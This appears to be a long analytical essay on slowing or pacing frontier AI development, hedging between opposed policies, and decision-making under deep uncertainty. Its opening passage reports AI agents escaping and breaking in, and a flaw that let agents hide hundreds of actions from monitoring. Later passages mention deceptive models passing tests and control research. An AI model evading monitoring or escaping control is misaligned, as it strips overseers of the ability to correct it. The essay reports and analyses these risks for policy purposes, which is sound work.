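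These pauses ended quickly, and the September one uncovered flaws that OpenAI had not known about. However, the July and September pauses began after an AI system had escaped, not after a test showed that it could. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

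Fortune (2026) reports that American export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Anthropic's models later returned, which shows that a government can lift a restriction on AI within weeks. But this restriction applied to the use of finished models, and a long ban on training might create groups that benefit from keeping it.

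By August, progress had slowed enough that Siegler's column *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the industry to racing drivers under a caution flag, although the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed *pre-training*, the long first stage in building a model. Work on the next model will not begin until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

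UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it, and that Anthropic would extend it if security was still not good enough in January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

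Anthropic's delay shows that one company can slow down briefly without waiting for the others. Its shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, though a broker recommended them that day and they joined a major stock index. Investors might react differently to a year-long delay.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei wants far more than six weeks. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he asked for an extra year or two. That is longer than the American lead over China, so either Chinese companies would have to slow down too or the United States would have to risk losing its lead. In a November sequel, he argues that voluntary steps are not enough and proposes five principles for a federal law. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer account in Chinese, describes all five.

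Three of the principles would give outsiders more information and control. Companies would assess risks before each training run, government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. The fourth principle would limit how fast AI can improve itself without human involvement. The fifth would deliberately slow frontier AI development, either by capping the computing power companies use to make AI more capable or by forbidding them to train or use models above a certain capability level without suitable safeguards. Amodei prefers the second method, a conditional pause written into law, and would let a public authority set the levels.

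Amodei also suggests a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. The regulator could lengthen it, and some safety work would be exempt. He compares the mechanism to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

The waiting period matters more as progress speeds up. If a company takes a year to build each model, a 90-day wait takes away AI help for at most a quarter of that time. But if AI could design its own successor in ten days, the wait would stretch each cycle from 10 days to 100. The wait therefore slows development little in a bounded world and most in an intelligence explosion, and nobody has to know *p* for this to work. However, it would not limit how much each model improves on the last, and a company could try to avoid it by describing a much better model as a minor update.

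A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would move up a level only after showing that its safeguards could handle the risks at that level. It would first have to show that people can see and understand what the model is doing. They suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate it differently, which makes it hard to use as a common trigger. The proposal leaves open what role governments would play and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

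An agreement between the companies might be illegal, since competition law restricts deals between rivals to produce less. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws still called on the companies to set up a shared pacing framework immediately. A federal law would avoid the legal problem, but critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but barely argues for it. If Amodei is wrong, an extra year or two may not be enough.

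### Building the brakes before using them

People who disagree about whether to slow AI development can still agree to make a slowdown possible. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that 1,386 of them have signed. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research and could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing that progress.

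As The Decoder points out, the letter requests the ability to slow down rather than a pause, and the signatories disagree about when to slow down. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao thought people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. By a rough count soon after publication, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, so the letter does not show what most people at these companies think.

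MIRI's *Summary* of its 2025 paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a more detailed version, the *Off Switch*. Governments would first create the equipment, laws and institutions needed to monitor AI development and shut down dangerous projects, without having to agree beforehand that a halt is necessary. A *warning shot*, meaning a disaster that convinces people of a greater danger, might then lead to a short pause in one country or many. During that pause, governments could negotiate a long moratorium that still allowed specialised AI for uses such as medicine. MIRI does not want governments to rely on a warning shot, because the first disaster could leave no chance to respond.

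The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives an idea of what the equipment would have to do. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. Governments would track down existing AI chips, follow new ones from the factory, and inspect how people use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict some research, because better algorithms could let developers get around a limit on computing power.

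Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. MIRI answers that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies can make. This is convincing for new frontier models, but much less so for models that people have already downloaded, which need far fewer chips to run. MIRI also concedes that chip controls will become less promising if the supply chain expands. The best argument for building an off switch before anyone agrees to use it is therefore that waiting could make it impossible to build later.

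In the two-stage example, if an off switch cut the chance that limits come too late from 50% to 10%, the value of starting with Prepare would rise by 2.4 at *p* = 0.3. The off switch would be worth building if its drawbacks amounted to less than that. They include inspections, the possible leak of industrial secrets, and a new power that officials could misuse even in a bounded world. MIRI considers the risk of authoritarian rule fairly low if countries build the system together, and greater if one country has already gained a decisive lead.

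The off switch is also useless if nobody is willing to use it. Nate Soares of MIRI criticises the July letter for playing down the danger. He writes that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was 2–20% or above 90%. He also thinks the security measures and oversight the letter mentions would be futile against AI that keeps improving itself. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks fewer people would have signed it if the wording had been stronger. Before the July breach, he would have called a forced slowdown premature, partly because the tools for one were so poor.

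### Making second place safe

Frelinger and Mueller propose to reduce the advantage of reaching AGI first, rather than change the pace of AI development. They think countries race because they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their AGI Rideout strategy draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The best known was the missile submarine, which could survive a surprise attack, so neither side could expect to win by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that US leaders have as many long-term options as possible.

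The strategy imposes no restriction that might become permanent and needs no worldwide inspection of chips. It could also make a later pause easier, because a country that would be safe in second place can risk slowing down. But a rival might mistake the new defences for preparations to attack, and speed up its own programme.

The strategy offers much less protection against a system that escapes human control. MIRI makes a similar point about a plan in which countries deter each other by threatening to sabotage advanced AI projects. Even if governments stopped racing for military advantage, companies could still build dangerous systems to make money.

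## Splitting effort between opposed bets

A government might want both to prepare to stay safe if a rival leads in AI and to pursue a pause, which protects the country from an AI system that escapes control. A *hedge* is an action that someone takes because it helps where their other actions fail. For example, a farmer may plant one crop that survives drought and another that survives floods, and accept a smaller profit in an ordinary year.

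In the toy example, suppose again that effects scale with effort. The table compares the single options with three mixed programmes.

| Programme | Bounded world | Unbounded world | Largest regret | Expected value at *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Restrict | −10 | +40 | 30 | 5 |
| Spread | +20 | −60 | 100 | −4 |
| Prepare | +5 | +15 | 25 | 8 |
| 50% Restrict, 50% Spread | +5 | −10 | 50 | 0.5 |
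| 65% Restrict, 35% Spread | +0.5 | +5 | 35 | 1.85 |
| 25% Restrict, 75% Prepare | +1.25 | +21.25 | 18.75 | 7.25 |

The even split of Restrict and Spread does harm in the unbounded world, but the 65/35 split helps in both worlds. A split helps in both only if Restrict's share is between 60% and about 67%, which leaves little room for error. The 65/35 split is also a poor choice for anyone who could choose Prepare, which does better in both worlds. Most of the good each bet does only offsets the other's harm.

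Moving a quarter of the effort from Prepare to Restrict works better. It loses 3.75 in the bounded world but gains 6.25 in the unbounded one, and it cuts the largest regret from 25 to 18.75, the lowest any mix of the three options can achieve. The programme would still help in the bounded world as long as Restrict's share stayed below a third.

### When two bets hedge and when they cancel

Splitting effort between two bets is a hedge only if they lose in different worlds. If wide release also helped terrorists in the bounded world, making Spread worth −5 there instead of +20, both bets would lose in that world, and so would every split between them.

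Even when the two bets lose in different worlds, no split between them helps in both worlds unless the product of their gains is larger than the product of their losses. For Restrict and Spread, the gains are 40 and 20, with a product of 800, and the losses are 10 and 60, with a product of 600. If Spread lost 80 instead of 60 in the unbounded world, the products would be equal and the best split would only break even.

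Two efforts cancel out when they push the same thing in opposite directions. A foundation could pay one group to campaign for a licensing law and another to campaign against it. If the campaigns were equally effective, the foundation would have spent its money and changed nothing, whether the law would help or harm.

Half a policy may also have much less than half the effect. Anyone can download a published model, so a modest amount of open release might defeat a restriction that binds everyone else. If it did, the 65/35 split would be worth −21 in the unbounded world, because Spread would still do 35% of its harm and Restrict would do no good. Restrict and Prepare fit together more easily, since officials can also use Prepare's monitoring to enforce limits.

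### Why an average never calls for a mix

When returns are constant, the expected value of a mix is the weighted average of its parts' expected values, so it cannot exceed the best of them. At *p* = 0.3, the mix of Restrict and Prepare is worth 7.25, and Prepare alone is worth 8. At *p* = 0.5, the mix is worth 11.25, and Restrict alone is worth 15. All three options tie at *p* = 3/8. A strategist who has a value for *p* and maximises expected value therefore never needs to hedge.

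Investors diversify because losing all their money would hurt them more than doubling it would help. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, considers this a poor model for charity. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he argues that a funder whose project does no good suffers nothing comparable to bankruptcy, so it should accept the risk if the possible benefit is large enough. AI policy differs because some failures would be permanent, but a strategist can count extinction as a very large loss in the payoffs, and the average payoff will still favour a single option.

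### Reasons to split the effort anyway

The calculation changes if returns diminish. Suppose both benefits and harms grow with the square root of effort, so that half the effort has 71% of the full effect. At *p* = 0.3, the best programme then puts 28% of effort into Restrict and 72% into Prepare, for an expected value of 9.4 instead of 8. Even a strategist who isn't trying to avoid risk would split effort this way, because the first experts hired to design a licensing system achieve more than the last few added to a crowded monitoring programme.

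Karnofsky roughly estimates that giving a charity ten times the money does only about twice the good. Suppose a funder could back ten causes, and a tenth of the budget would do 5 units of good in the best cause and 1 unit in each of the others. Putting everything into the best cause achieves 2 × 5 = 10 units, while dividing the money equally achieves 5 + 9 = 14. Concentrating would win if the best cause were more than nine times as good as the others. Mistakes in the estimates strengthen the case for dividing. If a tenth of the budget would really do 1,000 units of good in one cause and none in another, but the funder didn't know which causes these were, dividing the money would achieve about 1,011 units on average, and backing the apparent favourite about 208.

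A small programme can also teach people how to run a larger one. In the two-stage example, a strategist who starts with Prepare might get a warning too late to impose limits. Assume that putting a quarter of the early effort into Restrict gives officials enough practice to expand the limits in time, and that officials can still lift the limits if the world turns out to be bounded. At *p* = 0.3, this mixed start is worth 22.25, while starting with Prepare alone is worth 22.4 − 6*q*, where *q* is the chance of a late warning. The mixed start is better once *q* exceeds 2.5%. Practice would probably remove only part of the delay, but the hedge could still be worthwhile because it gives up only 0.15 even if there is no chance of a late warning.

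People who disagree may also split the effort as part of a bargain. If the two advisers who put *p* at 0.05 and 0.65 each control half the effort and back their favourite option, the result is an even split between Restrict and Spread. The first adviser expects that split to be worth 4.25, and the second expects −4.75. If both switch to Prepare, they expect 5.5 and 11.5, so both are better off by their own estimates without changing their minds about AI. The second adviser would still gain from a deal that gave a third of the effort to Spread, which puts the first in a strong bargaining position.

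Karnofsky imagines a similar bargain between people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up much richer than the others will support everyone's causes, up to the point where returns diminish. Someone who kept a tenth of a fortune for their own cause would still do half the good for it that the whole fortune could have done, and if somebody else became rich, their cause would gain far more than it would without the agreement. This is a good argument for funding causes that only compete for money, but it is weaker for Restrict and Spread, because supporters of either might prefer that nobody funded the other.

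### Hedging without agreed probabilities

Karnofsky's funder can estimate how good each cause is. St Jules (2020) argues in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* that a mix of projects can be worth choosing even when nobody can settle on such estimates. He represents each project by a range of plausible effects on several groups. The first three rows below show his invented figures, and the last row shows the total effect of spending one unit of money on poor people, four on farmed animals and five on wild animals.

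| Project | People | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Help poor people | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| Help farmed animals | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| Help wild animals | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Mix of all three | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

Helping poor people might harm farmed animals, for example, because people eat more meat as they become richer. Each project could harm at least one group, but the mix helps all three even if every effect is at the bottom of its range. St Jules concludes that people should judge whole portfolios, not each project alone. He thinks it irrational to choose a portfolio that is worse than another on some plausible view and better on none. This rules out the 65/35 split when Prepare is available. He also likes portfolios that beat doing nothing on every plausible view, but calls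 this a personal preference.

One reader objected that the hedge is unnecessary if the three columns can be added together. The worst cases then add up to −250 for the project on poor people, −10 for the one on farmed animals and +80 for the one on wild animals. Spending all ten units on wild animals would guarantee a total of at least 800, compared with 110 for the mix. The reader showed that, in general, if the worst cases of a portfolio add up to a positive total, so do those of at least one project in it.

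St Jules accepted this and gave two situations in which a hedge is still useful. The first is when the columns have no common unit, as when someone doesn't know how to compare a person's suffering with a chicken's. The second is when the worst cases can't happen together. For example, if one project is worth anything from −1 to 2, and another is always worth 1 minus that amount, either could do harm but the pair is always worth 1. Restrict and Spread are like this pair because each does harm only in the world where the other helps, so the objection doesn't rule out a hedge against the capability ceiling.

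A second difficulty is that portfolios are compared with doing nothing. St Jules concedes that inaction has no special status for someone who cares only about outcomes, and a different baseline can change the verdict. If a government already runs Prepare, replacing it with any split of Restrict and Spread would make the outcome worse in at least one world. A portfolio also cannot offset a harm that someone considers wrong regardless of the benefits. A person who believes that governments may never restrict research will reject a programme that puts a quarter of its effort into Restrict.

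The guarantee also depends on the ranges being right. If the wild-animal project's minimum value to wild animals were 80 instead of 100, the same mix could harm them, and the strategist would have to find new proportions. People disagree about whether policies for advanced AI help at all, so it is hard to see who could supply ranges that everyone trusts.

### One hedger or a whole community

Karnofsky does not think someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, should divide it between worldviews. Such a gift is too small to push any cause to diminishing returns, and one donor has no staff to train. A donor who wants a balanced community should therefore look at what others fund. If Restrict should get a quarter of all money but already gets half, the donor should give everything to Prepare.

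It is harder to say whether the community as a whole has a duty to hedge. If it has to do good on every plausible view, some of its members must work on whatever the others are harming. St Jules doubts that there is any basic reason to make choices as a community, since the group's boundary is fairly arbitrary, though cooperating may still be useful. He adds that people can offset a side effect later, or assume that someone else will. Relying on others saves effort, but everyone may do the same.

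Opposed policies need someone to coordinate the total effort. If half of a community specialises in Restrict and half in Spread, together they produce the even split, which is never better than Prepare. A government is large enough to do this coordination, but it often faces choices it cannot divide, such as whether to let a company publish a particular model.

### A funder that backs several worldviews

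Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the best-known organisation to hedge in this way. It puts substantial resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, an approach Karnofsky called *worldview diversification*. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. These can include beliefs about facts, values and how to handle uncertainty.

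The choice between funding human health and chicken welfare can depend heavily on such beliefs. In 2016 Karnofsky cited an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that a malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100. By the funder's own estimate, campaigns against battery cages could produce the equivalent of a year of hen's life for about one cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if the two years count equally, and none if chickens don't matter. On these estimates, a 1% chance that chickens matter as much as people would be enough to give the campaigns the higher expected value.

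Karnofsky's *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018) proposed dividing the funder's money into "buckets" for different worldviews, partly according to how credible each one is and how much is at stake if it is right. One argument for dividing the money is that returns diminish, but this works only when the best cause is less than nine times as good as the rest. Karnofsky accepts that a difference of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. He replies that, after allowing for doubts about the whole method of calculation, he thinks of the worldviews as roughly similar in expected value. He says he finds this hard to model formally, so the reply relies heavily on his judgement. His other reasons include a bargain between people with different values, and the value of having experienced staff in many fields, who would let the funder change direction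 quickly.

Coefficient Giving now gives the disagreement about values more prominence. *Worldview Diversification* says the strongest reason to diversify is that worldviews may have no common scale, in which case nobody could work out which has the highest expected value. The organisation calls this position controversial and accepts that its giving will fall short of the maximum by any single standard. This is a more direct answer to the 10,000-fold comparison, but it works only if the comparison is meaningless, not just very uncertain.

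Coefficient Giving uses four worldviews, which centre on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). In 2026 it was expanding its work on AI and biosecurity while committing $1 billion to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. These causes mostly compete for money without undoing one another's work, so hedging is easier for the organisation than for a strategist who has to choose between Restrict and Spread.

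Coefficient Giving's bet on AI has already proved useful in one way. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, was at first somewhat sceptical of the focus on AI risks. The funder still helped start Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents' break-ins in July 2026. If it had waited until everyone was convinced, it could not have created that expertise in a few weeks. But this one success is weak evidence for splitting effort, because a funder that put everything into AI would have helped start Redwood too.

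### Anthropic's portfolio of scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) described a hedge against a different unknown, the difficulty of making advanced AI safe. It set out three scenarios and called the company's research plan a "portfolio approach".

| Scenario | How hard safety is | Anthropic's planned role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are already largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps help policymakers with wider social risks |
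| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful AI and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control AI that is far more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and warn the world not to build it |

Anthropic gave no probabilities for the three scenarios. It wanted research that would be useful in all of them, and aimed to develop better ways to make AI safe and to measure how safe it is. Repeated failures of the safety methods would be evidence for the pessimistic scenario. The company expected to move resources quickly as it learned more, and said it should assume the pessimistic scenario was possible until it had good evidence otherwise.

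Measurement, like Prepare, is useful however hard safety turns out to be. But the plan also included an opposed bet, which was to build the most advanced models. Anthropic argued that serious safety research requires them, while acknowledging that such work could speed up a dangerous technology. In the pessimistic scenario, building those models does harm, and the company's warning would have to do enough good to make up for it.

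The plan therefore depended on finding out which scenario was real, and that has been difficult. Anthropic had foreseen that if a model passed even very hard tests, the scenario could be either very optimistic or among the most pessimistic, since a deceptive model would pass too. It hoped to tell the two apart through *interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings. In November 2025, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged current models fairly well aligned but thought that little evidence had ruled out the harder scenarios. People can still check what these models do, and developers had done very little training on long real-world tasks, which he considers the most likely source of serious misalignment. His colleague Jan Leike, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, describes the work so far as being on "easy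 mode".

Hubinger still wants several lines of research at once. One of them, *control*, aims to stop a misaligned model from sabotaging safety research. It is a hedge in the strict sense because it matters most if attempts to align the model have failed.

Anthropic's experience with another set of risks suggests that a warning may also fail to persuade anyone. The company hoped that reaching a capability threshold in its 2023 safety policy would convince governments and competitors to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reports that this mostly did not happen. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Evidence that a model is hiding its aims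 could be even more ambiguous than this evidence about biological risk.

Anthropic's published plans now separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public but non-binding goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, most of them tied to dates rather than scenarios. Anthropic also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models.

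In October 2026, Anthropic retired the roadmap's main alignment goal while it considers which goals would work best. Part of that goal was a check of training data for conflicts with the principles Claude is meant to follow, which had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Anthropic also added a framework for policies that target the pace of AI development as a new goal. This goal is closer to what the 2023 plan had promised for the pessimistic scenario. Anthropic is to publish either a proposal or its reasons for not making one by 15 January 2027.

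## When no comparison seems justified

To hedge, a strategist has to know roughly what each option would do in each world. Some philosophers doubt that anyone knows this about actions with large and distant effects. In their view, the reasons for and against a policy can be so hard to balance that the policy is not better than its rival, worse, or exactly as good.

In "Cluelessness" (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about consequences. Suppose you help an old woman across a road. This delays a few drivers, so some couples conceive at a slightly different moment and have different children. One of those children might have a descendant who starts a war, but so might the children they would otherwise have had, and you have no reason to think either is more likely. You can therefore treat these unknown effects as cancelling out and decide based on the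 effects you can foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

In *complex cluelessness*, some reasons suggest that an action's unknown effects make it much better than another, other reasons suggest the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them. For example, malaria nets save children's lives, which changes the size of later populations. More people might mean more inventors, or more pressure on the climate. Similarly, a licensing law for AI may give safety researchers time, but it may also put a dangerous amount of power in a few hands. There are real arguments for both effects, so nobody can assume that they cancel.

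### A range of credences

The strategist may feel that any single value of *p*, the credence that the world is unbounded, would be made up. People with *imprecise credences* hold a set of probabilities instead of one number. Suppose the strategist can rule out values of *p* below 0.1 and above 0.6, but can't narrow the range further. Each option then has a range of expected values.

| Option | Expected value at *p* = 0.1 | Expected value at *p* = 0.6 | Where it is the best option |
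|---|---:|---:|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | Nowhere |
| Restrict | −5 | +20 | *p* above 3/8 |
| Spread | +12 | −28 | *p* below 1/6 |
| Prepare | +6 | +11 | *p* between 1/6 and 3/8 |

Under a rule called *maximality*, the strategist excludes an option only if some rival does better at every credence in the range. Prepare beats doing nothing throughout the range, so the strategist excludes doing nothing. But Spread beats Prepare at the bottom of the range and Restrict beats it at the top, so the strategist may choose any of the three. Imprecise credences don't always prevent a comparison. If the range ran only from 0.2 to 0.35, Prepare would beat every other option.

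Options that maximality leaves unranked are not tied. If two options were tied, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But adding 1 to both of Prepare's payoffs raises its range to between 7 and 12, and Restrict still does worse at one end and better at the other, so maximality still does not rank them.

The table treats the payoffs as known, but scenario scrutiny showed that preparation can backfire, for example if someone steals a model through an auditor. Suppose Prepare could be worth anything from −10 to +15 in the unbounded world. At *p* = 0.6 and the lowest payoff, its expected value is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−10) = −4, so it no longer always beats doing nothing. Restrict and Spread don't either, since each has a negative expected value somewhere in the range. The strategist may now choose any of the four options.

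In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen argues that charities' priorities face the same problem, because the indirect effects of giving are overwhelmingly important and almost impossible to trace. If maximality is the right rule for such cases, many of the rankings proposed by *effective altruists*, people who try to do the most good with their time and money, appear to lack support. He concludes that no convincing decision theory supports those rankings while also taking the long-term future seriously and admitting how deep our uncertainty is.

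Greaves is less pessimistic. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, she and William MacAskill write that no plausible amount of imprecision would undermine the case for improving the far future. They don't think any reasonable set of credences includes one on which work against AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Whether they are right depends mostly on how likely such work is to do harm. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni gives the most detailed argument that nobody can tell how likely that is.

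### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni set out his argument in a series of essays in 2025. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates it as three premises about *impartial altruism*, which counts the good of everyone affected, however distant in space or time.

The *normative premise* is that an impartial altruist can't justify preferring one action to another just by saying that it seems good. They need grounds to expect that an idealised version of themselves would give the preferred action a higher expected value. This idealised self has the same evidence, but can work through every possible consequence and add them up.

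According to the *conceptual premise*, people whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse have no such grounds. They can't make up for this by choosing an exact figure or following a best guess, because they would have had just as much reason to choose a different figure or guess.

The *empirical premise* is that our picture is this coarse for every pair of actions open to us. We are largely *unaware* of what could happen. Some possibilities have never occurred to anyone, and we know others only by vague labels. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers an enormous number of futures of very different value.

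If all three premises are true, nobody has an impartial reason, on balance, to prefer any action to any other. On this argument, there can still be some reasons to support an AI safety project, but nobody can show that they outweigh the reasons against it.

Everyday decisions don't leave us this clueless. We can be confident that a sandwich won't kill us because we understand roughly how food works and have eaten many sandwiches. DiGiovanni thinks we have neither kind of evidence about our effect on the whole future. Nobody has watched a superintelligence develop or a civilisation spread through space, and no feedback will arrive in time to correct our mistakes.

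He also points to discoveries that seem to have reversed earlier advice. Early warnings about the dangers of AI may have helped inspire the companies now racing to build it. Telling people that farm animals are intelligent may lead them to eat a larger number of smaller animals, which could increase suffering. If such surprises were common in the past, more are probably still to come. One reader doubted the AI example and guessed that most people involved had always thought the warnings might backfire. If so, the example shows long-standing uncertainty rather than a reversal, but that uncertainty is still a poor basis for confidence.

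The considerations we know about may also be an unrepresentative sample, because people notice ideas that interest them or that their friends discuss. Even if most of the known considerations favour a policy, the unknown ones might count against it, and DiGiovanni sees no reliable way to correct for this.

### A worked example from AI safety

One of his examples is research on controlling misaligned AI. He divides possible futures into four kinds. In the first three, rogue AI, well-meaning people and malevolent people, respectively, permanently decide what happens as civilisation spreads into space. The fourth contains everything else, including futures where nobody from Earth colonises space. He estimates how much the research changes the chance of each kind, and how good each would be.

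In one version, the research lowers the chance of the rogue-AI future by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance of the future run by well-meaning people by 1 point, of "everything else" by 0.9, and of the malevolent future by 0.1. On an arbitrary scale, the rogue-AI future is worth 0.7, the future run by well-meaning people 2, "everything else" 0, and the malevolent future −0.2. The total effect is −0.014 + 0.02 + 0 − 0.0002 = +0.0058, so the research does good. The table shows three pairs of estimates from his example, and this version comes first in the first pair.

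| What differs between the two estimates | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value of a future run by well-meaning people: 2, or 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Chance of the rogue-AI future: 0.5 points lower, or 0.5 points higher at the expense of "everything else" | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Which future becomes likelier when the rogue-AI future becomes 0.2 points less likely: the well-meaning one, or mostly "everything else" | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

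Under the second estimate in the first row, rogue AI would create a better future than well-meaning people would. Someone who finds that absurd can delete the row. The other two rows still change sign, even though the well-meaning future is far better in both. Research could make the rogue-AI future more likely if, for example, it made companies complacent.

The example shows how little the estimates have to differ before the sign changes. He calls the figures wild guesses, so they can't show that control research is likely to do harm, or even that the two signs are equally plausible. A critic would need evidence that rules out one estimate in each pair, and someone who knows the field well may have it.

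A pause on AI development also has benefits and side effects, so a strategist could test it in the same way. The strategist would have to estimate how much the pause changes the chance of each future, including futures unrelated to AI, and how good each future is. If the pause's net effect is good on some plausible estimates and bad on others, maximality permits campaigning either for or against it.

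### Why robust strategies do not escape

People who distrust forecasts often look for strategies that seem good in almost any future. DiGiovanni replies that such a strategy must pass two tests. Preventing the event it targets must make the future better overall, and the strategy must actually prevent that event without causing larger effects elsewhere. Most people would agree that losing control of AI is bad, but that doesn't show whether a particular law makes it less likely. And a law might reliably slow one country's AI companies without anyone knowing whether that is good.

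DiGiovanni applies this to saving money for later, training researchers and leaving decisions to better-informed successors. These options could do harm, even though they look safe because they commit nobody to a particular view of the future. A training programme, for example, can also supply talent to the companies that build dangerous AI, and even a small effect on the arrival of superintelligence could outweigh the intended benefit. He also rejects the argument that spreading wisdom and cooperation must help because it has helped before. The evidence for that comes from ordinary human societies, and more capable people with bad aims can do more damage. One reader considered these risks and still doubted that they could outweigh such an obvious benefit.

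Maximality also undermines the usual reason for choosing "no-regret" policies. In the toy example with known payoffs, Prepare beats doing nothing at every credence between 0.1 and 0.6, and Restrict does not. But neither Prepare nor Restrict beats the other across that whole range, so under maximality, Prepare's consistent advantage over doing nothing gives the strategist no reason to choose it over Restrict.

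### Acting on a best guess

MacAskill answers that unforeseeable effects should cancel out, because an action is as likely to do unexpected good as unexpected harm. We can therefore rely on the effects we can estimate. DiGiovanni disagrees because each effect we discover should change our view of what else we are missing. If we learn that one kind of safety research has helped companies build more dangerous AI, we have some reason to suspect that other kinds have too. A reader replied that we should then update our estimates in the direction of the evidence. DiGiovanni responds that the evidence points in several directions, and its overall direction is unclear. This is a good objection to assuming that unforeseen effects cancel exactly, but it leaves open how large the remaining imbalance could be.

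Other critics point out that people have to act whatever they believe. Nate Soares of MIRI compares this to being told at gunpoint to name the minute when something will happen, and says you should give your best guess. DiGiovanni accepts that people must choose, but denies that this gives them an impartial reason to favor one option. A strategist who has to pick between Restrict and Prepare could decide based on what the law allows or what they have promised.

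A related objection is that people who leave options unranked can trade themselves into a worse position. A government might replace Prepare with Restrict, and later Restrict with a slightly worse version of Prepare. Maximality permits both steps, but the government ends up with a worse policy than it started with. DiGiovanni replies that the government can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing the last step. The objection succeeds only if people must judge each step without considering earlier ones.

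Two other critics, Lewis and Shulman, argue that exact credences lead to better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni asks how anyone could measure "better" without already assuming exact credences. In an earlier essay, *Should you go with your best guess?*, he also argues that the general case for a single credence is weak. His question about measurement is fair for the far future, where nobody can check the results. It has less force against someone who wants to know how a licensing law will affect the next ten years, because many of those results will become visible.

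Lewis's stronger argument is that our guesses about which actions do good may be slightly better than chance, since skilled forecasters predict hard geopolitical questions better than chance, often without tracing every cause. Even a small advantage would make the guesses worth following. If a guess is right 51% of the time, and being right gains 100 while being wrong loses 100, following it gains 2 on average.

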